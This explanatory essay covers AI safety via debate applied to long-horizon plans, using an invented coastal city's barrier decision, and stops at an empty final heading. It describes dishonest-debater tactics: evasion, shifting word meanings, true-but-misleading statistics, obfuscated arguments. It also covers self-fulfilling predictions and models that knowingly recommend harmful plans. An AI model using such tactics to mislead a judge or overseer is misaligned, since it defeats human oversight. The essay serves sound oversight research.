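# Debating long-horizon plans whose consequences are not yet observable

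## Plans that must be judged before their results are known

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check themselves. Two systems argue against each other, a judge who knows less than either picks the winner, and the winner is rewarded. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 for cases where trainers don't have the correct answers. Questions about the distant future are a clear example, because nobody can know the answers yet.

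In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) consider an AI system that is asked how best to deal with climate change, where "best" means that the earth has a healthy climate 100 years from now. Trainers usually reward a question-answering system when its answers match the correct ones. Here they could in principle follow the system's advice for a century and then base the reward on the state of the climate. That is probably too slow for training, and bad advice would harm the world in the meantime.

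Most tasks that AI agents learn today finish much sooner than long-horizon plans do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

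A hypothetical city on a low coast can afford to build a storm-surge barrier across the mouth of its harbour or to raise its dikes, but not both. The barrier takes eight years to build, and the city will judge it on flood losses over the following 30 years, so the full result will not be known until 38 years after the council votes. Two AI systems advise the council, both far better at hydrology and cost estimates than anyone who will vote. The council wants good advice this year, and whoever trains the systems needs some way to reward it this year.

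### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as choosing the side that told the judge the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

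Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the side whose turn it is doubts that anything further would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A thorough comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and a dozen other destinations. The debate follows only the line of argument that the two sides think decisive, but if both argue well, the result is evidence about everything they left out. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur who could never name the best opening move can still watch two strong players finish a game and count the score. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares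 debate to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

Debate is mainly a training method. The systems play many games, often as copies of one model playing against itself, and developers use the wins and losses to adjust the model. To save human time, they can train another model to predict the human judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the games. After training, they can skip the argument and stop the game after the opening answers. A council that stages one debate about its barrier may decide better after reading the transcript, but that debate doesn't train the systems, and any honesty they show comes from earlier training.

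Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope training will lead both sides to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because lying loses. They illustrate the claim with a game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. The honest player says that a small rectangle is on a cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to support each lie with another, and all of them must be consistent with the same photograph. When OpenAI staff played this game informally, the honest player tended to win.

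"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with machines. The judge was a small image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time.

Neither game carries over easily to the invented city. The debaters could not fake a pixel, so an argument could always end in something the judge was able to see. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that debate needs such evidence, since two systems cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The city's flood losses will become known only over the next 38 years. Its debaters can show the judge tide records, soil surveys and the cost overruns of other barriers, but not those losses. The digit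 and cat games do not settle the empirical question of whether a lie is still harder to defend when the deciding fact is in the future. Even for debate in general, the evidence is mainly theoretical, with limited validation at scale, according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

The theory of debate also has difficulty with questions about the future. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "quick" and "modest" mean that the time and memory needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. One such problem is running a simulation forward for a huge number of steps. One debater, Alice, states the simulation's final state and its state at the halfway point. The other,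 Bob, says which half contains the mistake. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A simulation of a million steps takes about twenty halvings.

That procedure fails for a flood forecast because weather involves chance. A dishonest Alice can choose the random events herself so that every step looks plausible but the whole sequence is very improbable. Suppose each year in the invented city has a nine-in-ten chance of passing without a damaging surge, independently of the others. A debater who wants to downplay the danger can describe thirty calm years in a row. Each calm year is plausible on its own, but the chance of all thirty is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, about 4%. An opponent can sometimes expose the deception by finding a measure that drifts in a way chance would not produce, but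 Irving and colleagues do not believe such a measure always exists, and they left open how to design a natural debate for noisy simulations.

### Outcomes that come late, outcomes that never come, and outcomes that the decision changes

Nobody can total the barrier's flood losses, or check a forecast of them, until year 38. Their only flaw as a training reward is that they are known too late. A trainer who cannot wait has to reward something visible earlier, such as a judge's verdict on a debate or an overseer's opinion of how useful an action looks before anyone takes it.

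Waiting will not reveal how the plan the council rejects would have turned out. If the city builds the barrier, nobody will ever observe 38 years behind raised dikes. The losses behind the barrier therefore cannot show on their own whether it was the better choice, because that requires comparing them with the losses the city would have had behind higher dikes. An analyst in year 38 could calculate what the storms that did arrive would have done to those dikes. This estimate would be much better informed than anything the council has now, but it would still rest on an argument that somebody would have to judge. The same is true of every "what if" about the past, such as whether the city should have started ten years earlier. A training scheme that rewards only observed results therefore cannot reward advice that people reject, however good it was.

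An answer can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts share prices and earns its reward when the price later matches. It predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the system enough, the prediction can bankrupt the company, and the system earns its full reward. In the invented city, a prediction might instead make itself wrong. If the council announces that the barrier will make a district safe, developers might fill the district with houses, and a single failure of the gates would then cost far more than the forecast allowed for.

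One way to address this is a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system rewarded according to what would have happened had nobody read its answer. Since the answer then cannot affect the reward through the world, the system has no incentive to make its own predictions come true. This is an awkward fix for plans because the council asks for advice in order to follow it, and what happens if nobody reads the advice is a poor guide to what happens when the city builds. Scoring the oracle's answer also still requires an observed outcome, so the council's wait remains.

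In debate, the reward depends on the judge's verdict and arrives before the plan has had any effect, so within the debate a debater gains from influencing the judge, not from steering the world towards its forecast. Everitt and colleagues recommend debate for the climate question, noting that it gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in any proposal and provides the reward without a century's delay, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the winning answer is right.

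### A forecast, a choice and a plan

The exact question the council asks also matters. "Will a surge above four metres reach the harbour in the thirty years after the barrier's completion date?" is a forecasting question. It has a date and a yes-or-no answer, and because the vote doesn't affect storms, the city will learn that answer whichever way the council votes.

Choosing between a barrier and dikes is a choice between strategies, so the judge only needs to rank them. This can be easier than putting a number on either option, as with Alaska and Bali. But two debaters who agree on every storm forecast can still disagree about the ranking, because it also depends on costs, on what people build where, and on how much the council minds a small chance of catastrophe compared with frequent minor floods. The last of these is a matter of values, which the judge can assess without knowing hydrology.

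The barrier is a plan of many steps, and one failure can waste the rest. The city has to raise the money, the ground has to bear the foundations, the contractor has to finish, and somebody has to close the gates when the great storm comes. Irving and colleagues propose one debate per action where a system has to act step by step and each action depends on how the previous one turned out. The city could debate the foundations once it has the soil survey, and the gates some years later, when it knows more. But the first vote could not wait for that knowledge, and it would have to take the later steps into account, because money for foundations is well spent only if those steps look likely to work.

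### What the model knows and what will happen

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, state an aim that makes sense for all of these questions, including those that no outcome will ever settle. If a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan has certain consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are. Their concern is a model that knows what a harmful plan would lead to, knows that people would object, and recommends it anyway. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew would foresee the harm and could train the model not to make such plans. The aim does not cover honest mistakes by the model.

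So a verdict can be right in the sense that it matches what the model knows or in the sense that it matches what will happen, and debate can at best secure the first. Suppose the best analysis available to the invented city's advisers gives the barrier a 70% chance of lower losses than the dikes. A debate that works will favour the barrier, but there is still a 30% chance that the barrier will turn out to be the worse choice over the next decades. Or the advocate of the dikes might win by concealing a weakness in the ground, and the dikes might still seem to have been an excellent choice because the storms don't come. One city's flood record is therefore not enough to show whether the debate worked.

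Debate also cannot supply knowledge that both sides lack. If the two advisers are copies of one model and that model underestimates the rise in sea level, neither will point out the error, and the judge will not learn of it from the debate, however sincere and well argued it is.

It is hard to get a model to report even what it does know. Barnes and Christiano warn that without a true answer to check against, almost any reward scheme tends to favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisors over the one the model believes. They also distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by seeing patterns in a great deal of data. Debate is suited to the first kind, because a debater can lay out the reasoning for the judge. An engineer with forty years on the coast may be justified in 90% confidence that a certain harbour will silt up, yet be unable to write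 an argument that would make a layman equally confident, and a model can be in the same position. Even step-by-step reasoning may run so long that neither side can find the flaw in it, a problem that Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments.

Sometimes nobody can tell how a plan will turn out. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise "nobody knows" would win every debate and the method would be useless. Ignorance about flood losses three decades from now will often be justified, but the council still has to vote and needs to hear which option looks better on present knowledge. Trainers would notice if their debaters claimed ignorance all the time. They might well miss the opposite failure, in which a debater answers confidently when it should have admitted ignorance and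 its opponent cannot win by pointing that out.

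## Turning a plan into claims a judge can decide

Two debaters need a question that specifies the alternative to the plan, the period and the measure for comparing them. For the invented city, it could be "If the council votes for the barrier this year, will flood losses in years 9 to 38 be lower on average than if it votes to raise the dikes?" The question "Is the barrier a good plan?" gives them almost nothing to disagree about, because one could list the barrier's merits and the other its defects, and every statement might be true.

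Each of those details can change the winner. If builders could finish the dikes in three years, a count that starts in year 9 would leave out five years when only the dikes would protect the city, because the barrier would still be unfinished. The words "on average" matter as well. Suppose losses over the thirty years would be $200 million if the barrier works, $900 million if it doesn't, and $500 million with raised dikes. If the barrier has a 55% chance of working, it will probably beat the dikes, but its average loss is $515 million, slightly more than theirs. Without "on average" in the claim, two debaters could agree on all these numbers and still both claim to have won.

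Barnes and Christiano had similar trouble in experiments where people debated physics puzzles, because some puzzles allowed more than one reading. They added a "question-definer", who answers the debaters' questions about what the wording means. This person doesn't see the debate or the right answer, and should know no more physics than the judge. The invented city could give the job to a clerk, who might have to say whether "flood losses" include lost trade.

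Barnes and Christiano also have the judge decide which of two answers to a question is better, instead of whether a claim is true, because some claims are hard to call true or false. Their example is "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. Comparing answers suits forecasts too. "The gates have a 1% chance of failing in any storm" will never turn out true or false in the way that "the gates failed last night" does, but a judge can decide on today's evidence whether 1% is a better answer than 5%.

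Debaters can also supply the alternative in a comparison. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two holiday destinations, two opening answers are enough to find the best one, however many there are, because a debater who names a worse destination loses to an opponent who names the best. In the invented city, one adviser might answer "neither" and propose moving the lowest-lying houses. But this assumes the judge can rank any two options, which is the hard part for plans this long.

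### Adopting a plan and observing where others adopted it

The council wants to know what will happen if it builds a barrier. Records show what happened in other cities that chose to build one, but those cities may differ from cities that didn't in ways that affect flooding.

Suppose the records cover 100 other coastal cities, also invented, half on exposed coasts and half on sheltered ones. An exposed city loses $50 million a year to floods without a barrier and $20 million with one. A sheltered city loses $5 million without a barrier and $2 million with one. A barrier therefore cuts losses by 60% on either kind of coast. But exposed cities have more reason to build barriers, and 40 of the 50 have one, compared with 10 of the 50 sheltered cities. On average, cities with barriers lose $16.4 million a year and cities without them lose $14 million, so an advocate of the dikes can truthfully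 say that cities with barriers lose more to floods.

Statisticians call this confounding. The exposure of the coast affects both the decision to build and the losses. Confounding can make a plan look better or worse than it is. If mostly rich cities build barriers, and those cities also have better pumps and warning systems, the barriers will seem to prevent losses that the pumps and warnings actually prevented.

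*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes this kind of move. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they made their own case. The team therefore wanted rules under which both sides make a positive case and attack the other's. In the invented city, the barrier's advocate should compare exposed cities with other exposed cities and show the judge the 60%, as well as criticizing the averages.

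That comparison is possible because somebody recorded which coasts were exposed. The advocate of the dikes can still ask whether the cities that built dikes differ in some unrecorded way, and the judge must decide how likely that is without any figures. The claim in dispute should therefore keep the form "if this city builds", with the records of other cities as evidence for or against.

### One debate or one for each step

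If the council holds one debate per action, as Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters may remember the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best way to play, because each debate is zero-sum. An adviser should gain nothing in year five by defending what it said in year one.

Debating each step alone can go wrong, though. Suppose a barrier would cost $300 million and prevent $250 million of losses, so the council should reject it. If the council instead debates the foundations as a separate job, it might approve them and spend $100 million. Finishing the barrier would then cost another $200 million and still prevent $250 million of losses, so every later debate should favour carrying on. Those later verdicts would be right, but the city would still end up $50 million worse off because the first debate didn't consider the whole plan.

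Debating the whole plan as a fixed sequence creates a different problem because it ignores the city's option to change course. Suppose a $5 million survey has one chance in five of finding the ground too soft to build on. If it does, the city could raise the dikes instead. A debate that assumes the city will build regardless counts the cost of foundations sinking against the barrier. The best subject for the first debate is probably the first vote together with a rule for the later ones: do the survey, build if the clay is stiff, and otherwise raise the dikes. The council can still hold a new debate before each later vote.

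A long-horizon plan may run to hundreds of pages, but the judge doesn't need to read them all. Irving and colleagues let debaters commit to a long answer at the start and reveal only small parts of it as they argue. If one side has put something dangerous in the plan, the other can warn the judge about it without revealing most of the text.

### Building the tree

Decomposition is for claims that are too big for the judge to decide at once. The debaters split a claim into subclaims whose answers together settle it, and keep splitting until they reach leaf claims that the judge can decide directly. In the invented city, the judge needs to know how likely the barrier is to work and what the losses would be if it works, if it doesn't, and if the city raises its dikes instead. If both sides accept losses of $200 million, $900 million and $500 million for these three cases, the judge can calculate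 that the barrier has the lower average loss when its chance of working is above 57%.

The debaters then argue about that chance. The barrier is a conjunctive plan, meaning that all ten of its steps must succeed. The city must raise the money and win its permit in court. The ground must bear the foundations, the contractor must stay solvent, the gates must fit, and the barrier must pass its tests by year 8. After that, later councils must pay for upkeep, forecasters must give enough warning, the operator must order the gates shut, and the gates must close.

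An adviser who says that the ground will bear the foundations has to support this with further claims of different kinds. The table also includes a claim about values from another part of the tree.

| Kind of leaf claim | Example from the invented city | What the judge can check today |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Soil samples show stiff clay down to 30 metres | The laboratory's log, or a fresh sample |
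| Base rate | Of 60 large structures on similar clay, 57 stayed level | The 60 records, but not whether this site belongs with them |
| Causal mechanism | Stiff clay gives way slowly under this load | Load tests and the physics, but not whether something else at the site will interfere |
| Conditional forecast | If the clay is stiff, the piers will sink less than 20 centimetres in thirty years | Only the evidence behind the forecast |
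| Value | The city should accept a higher average loss to avoid one ruinous flood | What the council and its voters prefer |

A judge can check a disputed base rate without reviewing every past project. Irving and colleagues note that the halving procedure they use for simulations also works for the average of a large set of data. If the two advisers disagree about the average cost overrun of 128 past projects, they can repeatedly pick a half whose average they dispute, and after seven halvings they reach one project's accounts. They need to describe each half in a way the judge can follow, such as "projects finished before 1990". This settles the average but not whether these 128 projects were the right ones to average.

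People also have less experience with debates that rest on base rates. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a physics question about slinkies, the toy springs, because videos showed how they behave but none of the debaters could explain why. They say they don't require debate to work when a debater can only say that it has seen something happen but doesn't know why. Many long-range forecasts rest on this kind of evidence.

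Splitting a forecast produces smaller forecasts. By contrast, splitting a claim about how many prime numbers there are up to 20 leads to a claim the judge can check. The right answer is 8, so a debater who says 9 must have the wrong count for the numbers up to 10 or for those from 11 to 20. After a few more splits, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. The forecast "A surge above four metres will reach the harbour within thirty years" splits into thirty claims about single years. Each of those splits into claims about how strong the storms will be, whether one will arrive at high tide and how far the sea will have risen. Nobody can observe any of these today, and splitting them further does not change that.

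Splitting the plan into claims still helps, because it separates what the judge can check from what the judge has to decide from the advisers' arguments. The judge can check the tide records of the last hundred years, and the advisers can argue directly about whether those records are a fair guide to the next thirty.

The leaf claim should be a probability, because a story about one possible future can't replace a forecast. An adviser might describe a plausible run of storms in which the barrier saves the city. Irving and colleagues suggest that the opponent could reply with another plausible run that favours the other choice, which would be evidence that single examples can't settle the question. They add that a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a reasonable example.

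### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a conjunctive plan succeeds is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. For the ten steps of the barrier, with a vertical bar for "given":

P(success) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(S₁₀ | S₁ to S₉)

Suppose each of the plan's ten steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole plan then has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of success. That is well below the 57% needed to justify the barrier, so the council should raise the dikes.

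But success at the first step may also be evidence that the others will succeed. A city that raises the money easily may have voters who will keep paying and a treasury that attracts good contractors. If the first step has a 90% chance and its success raises the chance of each of the other nine to 97%, the barrier wins, because the plan's chance is 0.9 × 0.97⁹, or about 68%.

Backups also raise the plan's chance of success. Suppose each step is back at 90%, but has a backup, such as a second contractor or a hand crank for the gates, that works half the time when the step fails. Each step then gets done 95% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time, which again puts the barrier narrowly ahead. With both the good news and the backups, its chance is about 83%.

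So the words "given that the earlier steps succeeded" matter, because without them, ten steps with a 90% chance each are compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 90%. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the plan works 90% of the time. If exactly one step always fails, and each step is equally likely to be that one, the plan never works. Two debaters could therefore agree on the chance of each step taken on its own and still disagree widely on the plan's chance of success.

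### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, says in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to just under 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied at best a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

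*Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the argument, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that arguing this way is "a doomed methodology" and lists three errors. First, people don't properly ask how likely a later stage is given that the earlier ones succeeded, and even those who try find it hard to change their minds as much over an imagined success as over a real one. Second, they overlook ways around a stage. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anything looks unlikely once somebody has divided it into enough stages.

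These errors can greatly change the estimate for the barrier. A judge who ignores that the first success makes later ones more likely gets 35% instead of 68%, and one who ignores the backups gets 35% instead of 60%. Reluctance to use high numbers can cause an even larger error. If each step has a 98% chance, the plan has an 82% chance of succeeding, but a judge who finds 98% overconfident and says 90% will again get 35%. If the advocate of the dikes then splits every step in two, and the judge gives each half 90%, the estimate falls to 12%.

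The formula is still correct, since it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Jeff Kaufman defended its use in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the odds that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work for Kaufman. He replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he thought simulating his brain was fairly unlikely to cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

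Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine oneself in that world, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But he thinks the method helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, because it makes people consider each step. He also points to businesses that multiply the shares of people who get past each stage to predict how many will become customers. He says these predictions do much better than a guess at the total.

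The business example doesn't carry over well to the barrier. A company can measure the conditional probabilities directly by counting how many of the thousands of people who reach the third stage go on to the fourth, whereas the invented city builds only one barrier. But Yudkowsky's evidence is weak too, because a 2% forecast for something that then happens may still have been reasonable when the forecaster made it, as the reference entry accepts in Silver's case. Kaufman is right that it would take many more examples to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

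*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a debater lists many separate ways something could happen, rather than many steps that must all succeed. Suppose the advocate of the dikes names ten independent ways the barrier could fail and persuades the judge to give each a 5% chance. The estimated chance that the barrier fails is then about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the real chance is about 10%.

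### How splitting an event changes people's estimates

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. People judged an event more likely when the description "unpacked" it into the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description unpacked the alternative.

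In the theory, the judged chance of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s is "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. If "the gates will fail" has a support of 2 and "the gates will hold" has 8, the judged chance of failure is 20%. If a debater then mentions power cuts, silt and a hesitant operator, support for failure might rise to 4 and the judged chance to 33%, although nothing about the gates has changed.

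These findings are about lists of ways one event can happen, while Yudkowsky's complaint is about lists of steps that must all succeed. The findings support his complaint only indirectly, because a list of steps also reminds people of places where the plan could fail.

The effect also depends on what the list contains. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that unpacking an event into typical examples did not change its judged probability, while unpacking it into unusual ones lowered it. An advocate of the barrier might make failure seem unlikely by mentioning only unusual causes, such as a drifting ship that jams the gates.

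Omissions from a list may matter more. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to assess diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. People were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out. *Fault Trees* also reports that extra detail had only small effects, but that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. A judge may therefore not notice that the barrier's tree has no branch for upkeep. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point this out, if it has thought of upkeep itself.

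Detail can also make a plan look better than it is. The chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance of either one, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, explain that people sometimes judge otherwise because a combination can fit their picture of a situation better than one of its parts does. A vivid account of how the city will raise the money, hire a good contractor and close the gates in time may persuade a judge who would doubt the bare claim that the barrier will work.

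The evidence on planning is also mixed. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* cites research by Kruger and Evans in which people who split a task into steps gave longer, more realistic time estimates. Huang (2021) tested a similar approach, using to-do lists with online workers, and didn't find that it reduced the planning fallacy. We can't infer much from either result about an eight-year construction project.

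Both advisers can therefore try to gain an advantage from how they divide the plan. A sensible judge would ask each of them for an overall probability as well as one for each step. If an adviser gives the barrier a 70% chance of success overall, but the probabilities it gives for the ten steps multiply to 35%, the adviser has to explain the difference, and its opponent can attack the explanation.

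### Rules that hold debaters to their claims

A good decomposition is of little use if the debaters can avoid its difficult parts. Barnes and colleagues first tried free-text debates, in which dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. These debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

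The team replaced free text with structured rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously give two to four short claims supporting their positions. Each can then object to the other's individual claims or to the way those claims fit together. A debater can challenge an objection or accept it as part of its own argument. The next round deals only with one of the challenged objections. This continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge then decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

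In the invented city, the first round might be about average losses, the second about whether the barrier will work, the third about the ground and the fourth about how far the piers will sink. The judge never has to weigh the whole case for the barrier against the whole case for the dikes.

The last question can still be hard to decide. If one adviser gives the plan a 68% chance and the other 35%, they must disagree about at least one step, but they may differ only a little on each. The judge might have to choose between 97% and 90% for the chance that the contractor stays solvent. Later rules have to address how far a conclusion can depend on such small differences.

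A debater can normally win by pointing out a single flaw, which disadvantages an opponent whose argument combines many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author has overstated it. A debater can also summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, as the flood losses of separate years do, but they aren't sure it works in general.

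It is also unclear what the judge should conclude when a debater accepts an objection. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume the objection was probably valid, but were fairly sure this instruction was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to make any objection with a better than 10% chance of success.

Some debaters kept steering the debate back to the same question, so in their 2020 update Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. They also had each round include the question of which side's overall answer is better, given the answers so far. This helps when a debater's claims are all true but misleading. For example, the advocate of the dikes can quote correct figures for cities with and without barriers, and the other side can accept the figures but dispute what they show.

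Another dishonest tactic was to change the meaning of a word partway through a debate. In one physics debate, a debater argued that water would spill from a tub when air escaped from a floating iceberg. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air together, depending on which claim was under attack.

Similarly, the barrier's advocate in the invented city might claim that the barrier will be finished in year 8 and that a finished barrier will protect the city. It says "finished" means the gates are in place when its opponent attacks the date, but means the gates have passed a storm test when its opponent attacks the protection. It can defend each claim well on its own, but it has no single meaning of "finished" that makes both true.

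Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The system saves a copy of the debater from when it made the statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate has moved on to, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says "finished" means the gates are in place, the opponent attacks the claim about protection. If it says the gates must have passed a storm test, the opponent attacks the date. The opponent can also ask the question several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one suggested version for people uses a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate.

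In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which covers questions whose answers have checkable proofs of exponential length. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but worried about training, because cross-examination rewards a debater for being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent, although all of them are the same model. They suspected that the game has no stable solution. Cross-examination also establishes only what a debater means. An adviser can tell every questioner that the yearly chance of a dangerous surge is 2% even if that estimate is wrong.

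The 2020 rules also deal with claims that depend on each other. Suppose the barrier's advocate claims that the clay is firm under the north pier, and also that it is firm under the south pier. The honest opponent knows from a regional survey that a soft channel runs under exactly one pier, but not which one. If the opponent gives each claim a 50% chance, it seems to accept a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero.

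Barnes and Christiano therefore require debaters to answer each question as if the earlier answers of the debater who asked it were correct. The honest opponent can now say that the north pier has a 50% chance of firm clay and that, if the north pier has it, the south pier has no chance of it. The judge can see that the two claims can't both be right.

Under the same rule, a debater must give the chance of each of the barrier's ten steps assuming the earlier ones succeeded, as the product formula requires. The rule can't ensure that the debater imagines those successes well enough to give a good estimate. And the rule helped with the piers only because the honest side knew how the two claims were connected. In a much longer argument, a debater may know that something must be wrong without knowing where.

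## How long arguments about the future hide their flaws

In the halving procedure for simulations, Bob wins because he can always say which half of Alice's computation contains the mistake. Irving and colleagues proved their result for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always locate the mistake. Real debaters may sometimes be sure that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which step contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano describe this as the obfuscated arguments problem.

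Suppose both advisers in the invented city know from the records of hundreds of harbours that silt will jam the barrier's gates. An adviser rewarded for winning can still argue, in fifty plausible steps, that the gates will stay clear. Its opponent knows that one of the steps must be wrong but doesn't know which.

### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

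Barnes and Christiano found that online workers made poor judges, partly because they didn't pay attention. The researchers later accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition made sure that the debated puzzles would still be hard for the judge.

Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and examples of it now turned up in the debates. In one, Elizabeth Barnes played both debaters on a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had a good argument from Bernoulli's principle. Pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, so the pressure should differ between the pipes, and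 higher pressure should push water further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw when she argued the honest side.

She could have answered with the perpetual motion machine. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which the structured rounds were meant to avoid.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had debate rules against evasion and shifting definitions, but not against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. They published three as trees of claims, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree has a flaw, either a clearly wrong answer or a claim that its subclaims don't support. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim, and the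 early branches didn't show which half to search. The tactic also worked in free-text debates, but it was less useful there because dishonest debaters had easier tricks.

Barnes and Christiano also drew two honest argument trees for comparison, and these looked much like the dishonest ones. Each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement between the debaters at the leaves was about 100% against 96%. If the honest debater says 100% and the other says 98%, a judge has to be more than 99% sure of the claim before the honest answer is the closer one. The judge often needed that much confidence, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

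An honest debater can also lose by planning badly. In another honest tree, on a puzzle about three icebergs, the debater hadn't thought enough about which encyclopedia quotations would be available to support one of the claims. If the debate had ended at that claim, the honest side would probably have lost.

Honest debaters often can't give the reasoning that led them to a belief. They may have used intuitions and shortcuts that a judge has no reason to trust, so they have to build a longer argument without them. A judge therefore can't identify an obfuscated argument just by noticing that it isn't how the debater reached its belief. Whether the debater is honest or obfuscating, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore, and another who says it is too large.

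The evidence consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano report no win rates and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the trees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in Barnes and Christiano's work and say debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. The debaters in that earlier work were people who had agreed to defend wrong answers as well as they could. AI systems trained on debate might discover the tactic more slowly, or they might be much better at it.

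### How to build an argument nobody can fault

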